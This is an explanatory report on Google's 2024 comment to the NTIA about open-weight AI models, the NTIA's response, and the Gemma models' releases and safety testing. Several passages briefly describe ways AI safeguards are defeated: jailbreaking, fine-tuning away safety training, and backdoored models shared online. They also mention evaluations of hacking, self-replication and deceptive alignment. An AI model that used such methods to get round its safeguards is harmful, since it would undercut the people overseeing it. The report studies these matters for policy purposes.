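# Google's 2024 comment to the NTIA on open-weight AI models

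## The NTIA's request for comment and the report that followed

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, asked the public what the government should do about powerful AI models that anyone can download. Google responded on March 27, the last day for comments. In its 19-page filing, it defended the release of many such models, including its own Gemma models, but also anticipated future models that should stay closed by default. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic also submitted comments. In July 2024 the NTIA reported to the president that there was not yet enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out.

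### What a developer gives up with the weights

An AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of calculations. The model weights are the numbers in those calculations that are set by training on many examples, and they determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its training data and code may stay private, and a licence often restricts what people may do with the weights.

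Many companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send a request to the server and get the answer back. The developer can then monitor the requests, filter them and cut a customer off. According to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), publishing the weights lets users alter the model and run it on hardware they choose, and the developer loses control over what they do with it.

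Altering a model mostly means fine-tuning it, which is further training on new data, such as text in a language the developer neglected. Fine-tuning costs far less than building a model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training Meta's Llama 2 series took around $6 million in rented computing, an expense that anyone who downloads the models avoids. A hospital or a bank can also run a downloaded model locally, without sending confidential records to the developer.

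The same freedom lets a malicious user remove the safeguards by fine-tuning and share the resulting model. Users can also get around the safeguards on closed models, either by "jailbreaking" them with crafted prompts or by fine-tuning them through an API, which some developers sell access to. But a company that hosts its own model can screen the data customers send and mix safety examples into their fine-tuning. The NTIA judged that such measures do not work reliably once the weights are public.

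A release is also permanent, because the weights are a file that people can copy. A developer can take the model down from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but existing copies remain, and their owners can share them by other routes. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Very large or heavily used models are slightly easier to restrict because they tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can receive legal demands, while a small model can run on a laptop.

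### The order and the nine questions

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. Section 4.6 directed the Secretary of Commerce to ask industry, academia and civil society about the risks and benefits of widely available model weights, then send the president a report with recommendations. The Secretary was to do both through the NTIA and in consultation with the Secretary of State.

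The section covered only "dual-use foundation models". Under the order's definition, such a model has these features:

- Its training uses broad data and generally relies on self-supervision, meaning that the model learns from raw material without human labels.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters (for practical purposes, weights).
- It works across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

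The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had built-in safeguards.

The parameter floor was the weakest part of the definition. The NTIA read "tens of billions" as 10 billion, which left out many capable models, including Google's first Gemma models. By July 2024 the agency could point to Llama 3 8B, a Meta model under the floor that beat the company's older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks. Parameter count is a better guide to capability within one generation of models than across generations.

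The request for comment, which the Federal Register (2024) printed on February 26, gave the public until March 27. It had nine numbered questions, most of them with a string of sub-questions:

1. How should the NTIA define "open" or "widely available", and how long do open models take to match closed ones?
2. How do the risks of public weights compare with those of non-public weights?
3. What are the benefits, for competition, research, safety and national security?
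4. Would publishing other components, such as training data, change the risks or benefits?
5. Which evaluations and safeguards work, and can anyone regain control of weights that are already out?
6. What are the legal and business effects, including those of licences, and what does the history of open-source software teach?
7. Which voluntary, regulatory or international mechanisms could manage the risks, and who should lead?
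8. How can anyone plan now for technology that keeps changing, and is the amount of computation used in training a good threshold?
9. What else should the agency consider?

Nobody had to answer every question. NTIA (2024) counted 332 written comments, and the agency held two public events as well.

### Marginal risk

Much of the argument in 2024 was about what to compare an open model with. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools, such as web search, already allow. A model that explains how a pathogen spreads, for example, adds little marginal risk if an encyclopedia has the same explanation. The day after the request appeared, Kapoor and colleagues, a group of 25 authors that included employees of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, published a method for estimating marginal risk. Its six steps are to name the threat, describe the risk that exists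 without open models, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily defenders could respond, and state the assumptions.

One of their two worked cases is the automated search for software vulnerabilities. An attacker, anyone from a lone hacker to a state, could use a model to find exploitable flaws. But attackers could already use fuzzing tools, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, and free kits such as Metasploit. Defenders run the same tools on their own systems and pay outsiders to report bugs. The group knew of no malicious user who had automated the search with an open model. It was unclear whether closed models were much safer, because a request to find a bug looks much the same whether a security engineer or an attacker sends it. Language models could also strengthen the defence, for example by helping a fuzzing tool cover more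 code.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" concluded that, as of February 2024, the marginal cybersecurity risk of open models was low. This conclusion depended on three stated assumptions: defenders would keep better access to the best tools, they would invest in using them, and improving models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. Using the same six-step method, the paper found a considerable marginal risk for sexualised fake images of real people.

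Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the method cannot determine whether a model should be released, because it does not weigh benefits against risks and covers only threats that someone has already identified. They also applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. This result shows that evidence was missing and shouldn't be read as a finding of safety.

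The NTIA's report adopted the idea of marginal risk and made it stricter. A risk counted as marginal only if it was greater for open weights than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology and from models outside the order's definition, and added by future releases beyond the risk from open models already in circulation. The last condition is sensible when deciding about a particular release, since a restriction can't recall the older models. But each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of releases could add a lot of risk in total without any one of them adding much. The agency saw at least part of this problem and warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

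### The verdict of July 2024

The NTIA published its report on July 30, 2024. It wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with weapons than information already on the internet. It called the marginal risk for cyberattacks unclear, and thought phishing and other forms of deception might add the most risk in the near term. It concluded overall that the evidence could not establish either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they would never be appropriate.

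The NTIA's decision let developers continue publishing model weights. The agency had considered three options: restrict the weights of dual-use models, monitor them and prepare to act, or accept and even promote openness. It argued that a ban would hinder safety research and cut off the evidence needed to judge the risks, and that models from other countries would keep circulating anyway. Some commenters added that the First Amendment might protect the publication of weights, as some courts have held for software. The agency also argued that simply promoting openness would make it harder for the government to understand the risks or prepare for them. It chose monitoring, in three steps.

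The NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence by standardising audits and disclosures and, where appropriate and where it has the authority, compelling them. This recommendation also covered closed models, and perhaps applied most to them, because the agency treated the capabilities of the best closed models as a forecast of what open models will do later. It also recommended that government and outside researchers study safety and misuse, and that officials keep a file on each specific risk with indicators, a threshold for each, and a set of possible responses.

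The NTIA's central measure for evaluating the evidence was the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's arrival in leading closed models and its arrival in open ones. A restriction works best within that window, because an open model with the capability may be impossible to withdraw once it is released. The agency also wanted better measures than parameter counts, and more technical, legal and social-science staff to apply them.

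The government could act if a risk crossed its threshold, meaning that marginal risks substantially outweighed marginal benefits. It could require a licence before release, allow access only through hosted models or, in the extreme case, stop all public distribution. The NTIA wanted significant evidence before any of these steps. It also thought the best remedy would often be something else, such as controls on dangerous materials or better email filters.

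An appendix shows how the steps might fit together for a weapon that one person could build. Officials would ask how much training someone needs to build it with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to buy. If an average adult could build it even with materials from heavily regulated suppliers, the sample answer is to restrict that class of models. If building it took a doctorate and the same materials, the sample answer is to do nothing. For cases in between, officials could restrict either the models or the materials.

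The NTIA offered this grid only as an illustration and left the actual thresholds to specialists. It also admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond effectively. A harder problem, which the agency also acknowledged, is that most research examines models that are already out, so proof that a model's weights should have stayed closed may arrive only after their release. The agency's answer was to monitor closed models first. That works if it gives officials enough time to notice a danger, agree on a response and put it into force.

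### US policy after the report

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, which removed the legal basis for the NTIA's work on open weights. In July 2025 the administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which came close to the course the NTIA had declined to take. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers, said the government should create a supportive environment for open models, and asked the NTIA to help smaller businesses adopt them. An order of June 2, 2026 brought back some caution about the most advanced models. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported that it asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon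 and Haslett, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said the voluntary review framework that followed exempted open weights. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described the exemption as covering models made by US companies. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that in October the framework was still unpublished and its exact coverage unclear.

By late 2026 the worry in Washington was mainly about Chinese open-weight models. The lead of closed models over open ones, which the NTIA had wanted to measure, was short. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models trailed the best closed ones in cyber capabilities by only four to seven months. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House's select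 committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited an American developer's finding that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits on its own, and warned that its safeguards could be removed with a few thousand dollars of computing. This casts serious doubt on the low cyber risk that Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024. Even so, the committees' first recommendation was to build an American alternative. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the administration was considering a rule that would make US companies disclose their use of Chinese models, though it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. American developers remained free to publish their weights, and on December 2 *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported that the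 Business Software Alliance was pressing Congress to keep open-weight models available.

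## What Google argued and what it asked for

When Google commented, customers could use its most capable model, Gemini, only through Google's own products and servers, while anyone could download the weights of its smaller Gemma models. Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) defended both practices. It argued that the right degree of openness depends largely on what a model can do, so many current models should be open and some future ones probably should not. It was vague about where to draw the line because, in Google's view, the field had not yet agreed on criteria.

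### Five levels of access

The NTIA had asked what "open" should mean. Google objected to treating openness as a yes-or-no question, because a developer can publish or withhold each part of an AI system separately, including the weights, the training code and the training data. Google described five levels of access, drawing on a 2023 paper by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face about a "gradient" of release.

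| Level | What outsiders get | Google's example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Gopher, a 2021 language model from Google DeepMind |
| API access | Answers from a model on the developer's servers, sometimes with fine-tuning, under filters and limits that the developer can change | Gemini Ultra 1.0 |
| Restricted weights | The weights, for vetted researchers or developers under a licence | Meta's OPT models, at first |
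| Full weights | The weights, for anyone who accepts the licence, but not all of the code | Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma |
| Fully open | Weights, code and sometimes training data, with no restrictions on use | GPT-Neo and GPT-J from the nonprofit EleutherAI; Stable LM from the company Stability AI |

The scale is useful for describing releases, but the risk doesn't rise evenly along it. Risk increases most when a developer releases the full weights because, as Google noted, outsiders can then remove the safeguards and the developer usually can't take the release back. For the NTIA's question, this makes the release of full weights close to a dividing line. Restricted access can also become full access by accident. The NTIA cited press coverage of a model that Meta had meant for approved researchers but that leaked online in March 2023.

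Google also distinguished "open" from "open source". The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit, maintains the standard definition of open-source software, which requires a licence to allow redistribution and derived works and to place no restrictions on use. Google calls a model open if people can get its weights for free, whatever the other terms. It argued that the software definition does not always carry over to AI, where it is less clear what counts as a derived work or who deserves attribution, and that people were still working out what "open source AI" should mean. That is a fair point, but the distinction also suited Google, which wanted to keep conditions on use. Gemma's licence forbids certain harmful uses, which alone would disqualify the model under the software definition.

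### The benefits Google claimed

Google supported its case for openness with its record in software. Chromium, the free code behind its Chrome browser, also powers rivals such as Microsoft's Edge, and 24,000 models of phones and laptops run its Android system. In AI, Google cited the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, which its researchers published in 2017. It also cited AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and which Google said 1.5 million biology researchers use. Google expected open models to bring similar gains, because small organisations and people in emerging markets can experiment with them and build products without first paying to train a model.

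Google also argued that open models help safety research. Outside researchers had used BERT, an older Google language model, to demonstrate a way to reduce gender bias in a model's internal representations of words. Others had used open models to study how such representations work and to find adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to defeat a model's safeguards.

The research examples are better evidence than the software ones because this research often needs direct access to a model's internals, which an API rarely gives. A browser is a weaker comparison because a stranger can't retrain it to have dangerous abilities, and its maker can usually send out a fix.

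### Six reasons why open weights raise risk

Google then listed six ways in which publishing the weights adds risk:

1. Nobody can recall them once they are public.
2. Bad actors can fine-tune the model for harmful purposes, whatever its licence forbids.
3. Flaws and tampering spread downstream. Someone could publish a model that runs malicious code on the computers of those who download it, and a vulnerability in one model can pass into the models that others fine-tune from it. The operator of a closed model can patch it more easily.
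4. The developer has no central place to apply safeguards, such as classifiers that block certain outputs or measures against leaks of personal information.
5. Some capabilities may come to light only after wide use, so a developer may release a model on the false premise that it adds little risk.
6. Risks can accumulate across releases. Users can chain several open models together, and it is very hard to measure the risk of the whole system.

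Google's argument depends mainly on the fact that developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it. If they could, malicious fine-tuning, missing safeguards and problems discovered late would all matter much less.

By 2024, evidence supported some of the items on the list. The NTIA cited a 2023 paper by Pranav Gade and colleagues, who removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. It also cited a February 2024 post by the security firm JFrog about malicious models on Hugging Face that contained a hidden backdoor. The point about accumulated risk was more speculative. Google conceded that attackers can jailbreak closed models, so the second item describes a difference of degree between open and closed models.

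### The presumption against release

Google acknowledged signs of misuse in some current open models but judged that the benefits of many still significantly outweighed the risks.

Google proposed keeping the weights of some future models closed by default, but it put this more strongly in some places than in others. In the executive summary, it recognised a "potential future class" of models whose capabilities "may necessitate" a presumption against open release. In the body, it wrote that there is such a class and that its capabilities should lead to a "strong presumption" against release. In its answer on planning for the future, it went further, referring to thresholds beyond which developers should not share the weights openly at all.

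The summary of Google's comment states a softer position than the one Google argued for. The stronger wording seems the better guide to Google's view because it describes the models it covers, which are general-purpose ones with strong skills in areas such as manipulation, deception, cyber-offence or self-replication. Google saw no immediate sign of such risks in the open models of 2024 and wanted evaluations that would give early warning of them. But a good enough case for release could overcome even a strong presumption against it, and Google did not explain what would count as such a case or who would judge it.

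The cyber part of that description no longer looks hypothetical, because the open-weight Zhipu model that the House committees warned about in November 2026 seems to fall within the class Google had in mind. Google also wanted officials to compare an AI system with other widely available tools, and not to base policy on, for example, the risk that someone uses a chatbot as a search engine. This comparison has the same weakness as the NTIA's test of marginal risk, which is that each release makes the next look less harmful. The next model's capabilities would still count against it. The Zhipu model exposes a gap in the comment, because Google did not explain which consideration should take priority. Google's own warning about accumulated risk does suggest that the comparison shouldn't settle the matter alone.

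### An API first

Google suggested one concrete procedure for a developer's most capable models. Guidelines could ask the developer to offer such a model through an API, or in some similarly controlled way, for "an extended period" without major safety incidents before releasing the weights. During that time, customers would try things that the developer's testers had not thought of, and the developer could tighten the filters or switch the model off. This waiting period directly addresses the problem of capabilities that are discovered late. It would also guarantee officials some of what the NTIA later called the policymaking runway, at least for that model.

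A trial period behind an API without major incidents is only limited evidence that releasing the weights is safe, because API customers mostly work with the safeguards on, while someone who has the weights can train the safeguards away. The developer therefore also has to test the model by deliberately fine-tuning it to behave badly, as Google recommended. Google did not say how long the trial period should last, what counts as a major incident, or whether anyone outside the company would decide.

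The procedure would be easiest for companies that already sell API access, as Google does. The NTIA quoted a comment from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, which warned in discussing biological design tools that many academic researchers lack the time, funding and infrastructure to run an API. But Google's suggestion covered only a developer's most capable models and was aimed mainly at frontier models, so the burden would probably fall on companies that compete with Google by giving their best models away.

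### Capability thresholds and footnote 57

All of this depends on knowing which models are dangerous. Google preferred thresholds based on capabilities to ones based on training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Compute is simple for officials to compare with a fixed number, but Google argued that a small specialised model can be riskier in its own field than a large general one, and that a model can improve after training when users give it better prompts, further fine-tuning or access to the internet. It quoted a 2023 paper in which Tom Davidson and colleagues found that most of the enhancements they surveyed improved benchmark performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so a threshold based on training compute would miss most of the gains from these enhancements.

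Google proposed that experts start with threat modelling, which means working out which capabilities would let someone cause a particular harm. Policymakers, developers and others would then set a threshold for each capability, and a model that crossed it would need more testing, tighter security or some other measure. Google said the government should have a crucial role in setting thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It accepted that narrow compute-based assessments might supplement capability thresholds for the most advanced ("frontier") models.

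Google admitted that capabilities are hard to measure. A developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts, whereas a capability test needs a working model and may miss abilities that a better prompt would bring out. That is a good reason to use compute as a first filter. The NTIA recommended roughly this in July 2024. It said that numerical measures can pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and that officials should then consider other factors, such as the training data, capability test results and number of users.

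Google made its most direct request to the government in footnote 57, where it asked the Commerce Department to be cautious about restricting releases before government, civil society and industry had developed more precise definitions. It warned that restrictions based on a limited factor such as compute could block the kind of innovation that openness had produced in the past. In the meantime, Google said, developers of frontier models should weigh the risks and benefits before each release.

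This is in tension with the executive summary, where Google wrote that risk thresholds and red lines should be set by developers, governments and civil society together, "not by labs alone". The two positions are compatible if everyone agrees on definitions quickly, but if agreement takes years, the footnote leaves each developer to apply the presumption against release to its own models, with no outside check.

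### Liability near the end use

Google also wanted the law to place liability on whoever is closest to the end use of an AI product. Suppose a software company builds a patient-advice service on a downloaded model, and the service gives someone dangerous advice. The model's developer may not know that the service exists, but the software company, as the deployer, knows its users and can add filters, watch for problems and withdraw the product. Google concluded that the deployer should usually be responsible. It noted that companies are not legally responsible when third parties misuse open-source applications, and argued that clarity on this point for open models would encourage continued investment.

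For a case like the advice service, the argument is good. It is also compatible with Google's call for developer safeguards, provided that developers have a duty to test and document their models while deployers answer for how they use them. But Google did not explain what should happen to a developer that neglects this duty. It asked only for "frameworks" to ensure that upstream developers follow best practices, and the prospect of being sued is one of the main things that makes companies careful. (Google did mention that misuse can hurt a developer's reputation, which gives a famous company some incentive and an obscure one very little.)

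The argument is much weaker for the harms that made open weights controversial. If a criminal downloads a model, trains away its safeguards and runs it at home, there is no deployer in between, and the person closest to the end use is the criminal, whom the victims may never find. If, as Google claims, a released model escapes its developer's control, the developer can't step in afterwards, and the release decision may have been the last good chance to prevent the harm. Flaws that spread downstream raise a similar problem, because a small deployer may be unable to find a defect in a model that somebody else trained. The loss of control is therefore at least as good a reason for developers to take care before release as it is for relieving them of liability afterwards.

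The rule would favour companies that publish models for others to build on, including Google and Meta, and would shift costs to the businesses that use those models. It would also benefit small nonprofit developers, which could hardly survive a large court judgment. Google would still be liable for its own consumer products. The data company Databricks made a similar request. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, it asked for rules on highly capable models that put the obligations on deployers.

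### Security and research

The remaining requests were less contentious. Google wanted the NTIA to urge developers to protect their weights from theft, since careful testing and staged release achieve little if someone steals the weights first. It also promoted SLSA, a standard for recording how software was built, and proposed extending it to AI models. Users could then spot models trained on bad data and, if someone found a flaw in a machine-learning framework, tell which models needed retraining.

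Google asked for public funding for research on open models and for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data, and suggested a larger, global version. It also wanted a federal office to manage the government's use of open-source software, and asked the NTIA to watch how AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision, would change the risks.

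### How the comment was received

The NTIA recommended several things that Google had also asked for: better capability measures, standardised testing, support for the research resource and thresholds set in advance. Both also allowed for closing some future models. Many other commenters made similar requests, so the overlap is not evidence that Google's comment shaped the report.

The NTIA was more willing than Google to make measures such as audits mandatory. It listed mandatory staged release as a possible restriction, but did not recommend it for the time being. It cited a comment by Anthony Barrett for the idea, although Google had suggested much the same thing. The question of how regulation should apply across the chain of developers and deployers bears directly on Google's liability proposal, but the NTIA considered that question outside the report's scope.

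The NTIA cited Google's comment in four endnotes. Endnote 23 quotes Google on the gradient of access, alongside several commenters who made the same point. Endnote 152 quotes it on safety research, including the BERT example. Endnote 241 cites the comment in support of standardised testing but doesn't quote it. Endnote 260 quotes Google's warning that open models could accelerate harms such as deepfakes and disinformation. The agency did not quote the presumption against release in any of the four.

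Other accounts also left it out. The Open Source Initiative summarised Google's comment in two sentences, one on the need for a rigorous and holistic assessment and the other on the benefits for small organisations and emerging markets. A longer news story, The Decoder's *Google*, covered the spectrum of openness and the warning that releases are irreversible, but neither the presumption nor the liability proposal. Short summaries have to omit things, and the hedged wording in Google's own summary made this claim easy to miss, but it was arguably the most consequential one in the filing.

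### Google's position in 2025

A year later, the government had different priorities. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), filed on March 13 as advice for the coming AI Action Plan, Google welcomed the Trump administration's aim of sustaining American dominance in AI. It complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI, as quoted in *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal* (Wiggers, 2025). Its main requests, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025), were for public investment, balanced export controls, partnerships with national laboratories and federal pre-emption of state AI laws. Google's blog post about the filing began with investment and the energy supply AI would need.

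These requests are consistent with the 2024 comment, which also warned against hasty restrictions. Google was clearly putting less emphasis on caution about frontier models, but that shift alone doesn't show whether it would still presume against releasing the weights of the most dangerous ones. It did keep capability thresholds in its internal rules. In a report on the OECD's transparency site, Google described its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of protocols for severe risks from powerful models. The protocols use "Critical Capability Levels", some for misuse and others for deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. These levels resemble the thresholds Google asked for in 2024, but Google set them itself.

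## Gemma as Google's example of a responsible open release

Google told the NTIA that its handling of Gemma showed how a company could release weights responsibly. It had published the first two Gemma models on February 21, 2024, five weeks before it filed the comment. They had roughly 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, and both could run on a laptop. *Google unveils new family of open-source AI models called Gemma* (Kahn, 2024) reported that customers still had to pay for the more capable Gemini models, which also handled images and audio. Gemma worked only with text and, at first, only in English.

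Google had commercial reasons to offer both open and proprietary models. Tris Warkentin, a product director at Google DeepMind, told Kahn that developers often combined the two, and that Google hoped offering both would draw them to its cloud platform. Google was also worried about competition from open models. Tech Brew's *Is Google rethinking its open-source AI strategy with Gemma?* cited a leaked memo in which a Google engineer warned that open alternatives were "quietly eating our lunch".

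*Gemma* (Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, 2024) reports full parameter counts of about 2.5 billion and 8.5 billion. Both are below the executive order's minimum, so neither model was a dual-use foundation model in the legal sense. This limits how much Google's example can prove, because the NTIA had asked about models that might threaten national security, and Google described a process it had used on models too small to qualify.

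### How Google tested the first models

Google ran standard safety benchmarks on the Gemma models for problems such as toxic language and social bias, and had staff attack the models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"). It also reviewed fairness, privacy and wider social risks. It tested the models for dangerous capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines and keeps itself running.

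For these last evaluations, Google started with a base model, which is trained on large amounts of text but not trained to behave as an assistant. Testers fine-tuned it to make harmful behaviour as likely as possible, then measured on a continuous scale how close it came to a dangerous capability. Google called the result an "upper bound". The method suited Gemma especially well because Google also published the base versions, so an attacker could start from a model that hadn't been trained to refuse.

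Google reported no results of concern. The bound is an estimate, because it holds only if later attackers are no better at fine-tuning than Google's testers were. Google's warning that models can improve after training also applies here.

Google said it held open models to a higher bar than its proprietary ones because capability measurements are uncertain, a release is irreversible, and a developer can do little afterwards. These are good reasons for a wider margin of safety. Warkentin told Kahn that Google had tested Gemma's safety even more extensively than Gemini's.

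Outsiders could check very little of this. The *Gemma* report gives benchmark scores and a comparison on about 400 safety prompts, in which an updated 7B model beat a similar Mistral model 63.5% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. It has no results for weapons, cyberattacks or replication. Google had summarised such results for its closed models in *Gemini* (2023) months earlier, so it disclosed more about the dangerous capabilities of its closed models than about those of its open ones.

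Google also told the NTIA that developers should explain why an open release adds no marginal risk. For Gemma, it argued briefly that people already had access to larger systems, so the effect on overall risk would be negligible. This was probably right for models of Gemma's size in early 2024.

It may have missed one kind of risk. Kahn pointed to research at Carnegie Mellon University that used an open model's weights to generate prompts that also defeated the safeguards of most closed models. Such attacks might work especially well on Gemini because of what it shares with Gemma. Google's comment cited what appears to be the same research, a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues, as an example of the safety work that open models make possible. The attack helps defenders find weaknesses, but it also gives attackers a method they can use.

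### What the licence could enforce

People who used the first Gemma models had to accept Google's terms, including a policy that prohibited harmful uses. Google presented this custom licence to the NTIA as one of its safeguards. Such a licence can influence people who have something to lose and whom Google can identify. Google could threaten to sue a company that sold a product that broke the policy, or ask a hosting site to remove a model variant that violated the terms.

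Google acknowledged in the *Gemma* report that it could do almost nothing about someone who fine-tuned a copy in private for malicious purposes. Even if Google withdrew that person's legal permission to use the model, they would still have a copy.

Two years later, Google dropped the custom licence for its newest models. It released Gemma 4 on April 2, 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't limit what people use a model for. Earlier generations had more restrictive terms, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing*. In *Gemma 4* (2026), a post on its open-source blog, Google described the change as part of a long commitment to open technology, which it called good for its business, its users and the world.

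In 2024, Google told the NTIA that "open" should not always mean completely unrestricted terms, and it named the licence as a way to match the degree of openness to the risk. But it later dropped its licence restrictions for its most capable Gemma models up to that point. The change probably reduces safety only slightly, because the old restrictions mostly constrained people who were willing to obey them.

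### Stronger models and thinner disclosure

The Gemma family has grown in size and number since the comment. Google has also released specialised versions, most recently a model for searching text and other media, which Dua and Schechter Vera (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, announced in October 2026. The main generations are these:

| Generation | Parameters | Licence | Dangerous-capability results in the technical report |
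|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (2024) | 2B, 7B | Google's own | None |
| Gemma 2 (2024) | 2B, 9B, 27B | Google's own | Cyberattacks, weapons knowledge, self-replication, persuasion |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Google's own | Weapons knowledge |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | 2.3B, 4.5B, 12B, 26B, 31B | Apache 2.0 | None |

The largest models since Gemma 2 have been above the order's parameter floor, although size alone did not meet the definition.

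Google disclosed the most in *Gemma 2* (2024). In one set of 76 hacking exercises, where a model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve a secret, the 27B model solved 34, compared with 28 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 62 for the newer Gemini 1.5 Pro. On 13 harder exercises that Google had built itself, the 27B model solved one. It also attempted ten self-replication tasks, such as setting up a language model on a cloud server. It completed 22 of the 45 intermediate steps but none of the tasks, and even failed to install a Bitcoin wallet. Its knowledge of weapons was low. It was much better at building rapport. After a role-played chat between old friends, 80 of 100 people said they felt a personal connection with it.

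These results were mostly reassuring in 2024. However, Google ran the tests on the instruction-tuned versions, and it didn't report the upper-bound test with harmful fine-tuning that it had described to the NTIA. Google's comment had used Gemini 1.0 Ultra as its example of API access, and within months Google was giving away a model that did better than Ultra on the 76 exercises and the replication steps. This is consistent with Google's argument, since the presumption against release depends on how dangerous a model is and not on how it ranks. But it means that keeping the best model closed only delays the open release of a given capability.

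Google did less testing for Gemma 3. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) explains that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model often provides enough assurance about weaker ones, so Google ran a "streamlined" set of tests and reserved in-depth ones for models that might pose a heightened risk. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, because if Gemini can't plan a cyberattack, a weaker model trained with similar methods almost certainly can't either. The reasoning fails when the stronger model has the skill, because its result then doesn't show whether the weaker one has it too.

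Google repeated for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 that their effect on risk would be negligible, given the larger open models available. It added both times that it had received no reports of malicious use. The lack of reports is weak evidence, because a developer can't see what people do with weights on their own computers.

Gemma 4 was a much bigger improvement. According to *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the 31B model has a rating of 2,150 on competitive programming problems, compared with 110 for Gemma 3 27B. On a hard test of command-line work, it scored 36, compared with 4. The smallest Gemma 4 roughly matches Gemma 3 27B with about a tenth of the parameters. Compression lets the 31B model fit in about 19 gigabytes of memory. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presented the 12B version as a model for laptops.

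In 2024, Google claimed a higher bar for open models, but it later wrote that Gemma 4 went through the same safety evaluations as Gemini. It reported few violations of its content policies, even without safety filters, and said it had upheld its Frontier Safety Framework. However, it published no scores for cyberattacks, weapons or replication. Google may well have run those tests internally, but its published evidence on dangerous capabilities shrank after Gemma 2 while the models became far more capable.

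The benefits have also grown. Farabet and Lacombe (2026), in *Inside the Gemmaverse*, reported that India's health authority uses Gemma 4 to turn medical reports into standard digital records, in an app with over 100 million downloads. They also reported that NASA and two companies run Gemma on hardware in orbit. These examples come from Google's promotion, but the orbital example is a good case for open weights, since a satellite can't count on a fast connection to a company's servers.

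### The withdrawal from AI Studio

On October 31, 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, published a letter to Google's chief executive complaining that Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. She wrote that the links the model gave as evidence led to error pages and unrelated articles (BusinessGhana, *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio*). Within hours, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*). Google said it had not meant consumers to ask Gemma factual questions. Developers could still use the model through an API (Android Authority, 2025, *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet*).

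Google had closed one way of using Gemma, but these accounts contain no report of the weights being removed, and people kept using them. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (April 2026) tested Gemma 3n, a 2025 version, as an open-weight model. Google DeepMind's official documentation, *Google Gemma Open Models* (2026), still covered Gemma 3 in November 2026.

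Deleting the official files would not have solved the senator's problem, because anyone with a copy of the version that produced the false accusation can keep running it, and Google can't correct that copy. By the launch of Gemma 4, Google counted 400 million downloads of Gemma models and more than 100,000 variants made by other people. By August 2026, its download count had passed a billion. Downloads aren't the same as users or surviving copies, and TNW's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads* noted that Google gave no breakdown by model, year or platform.

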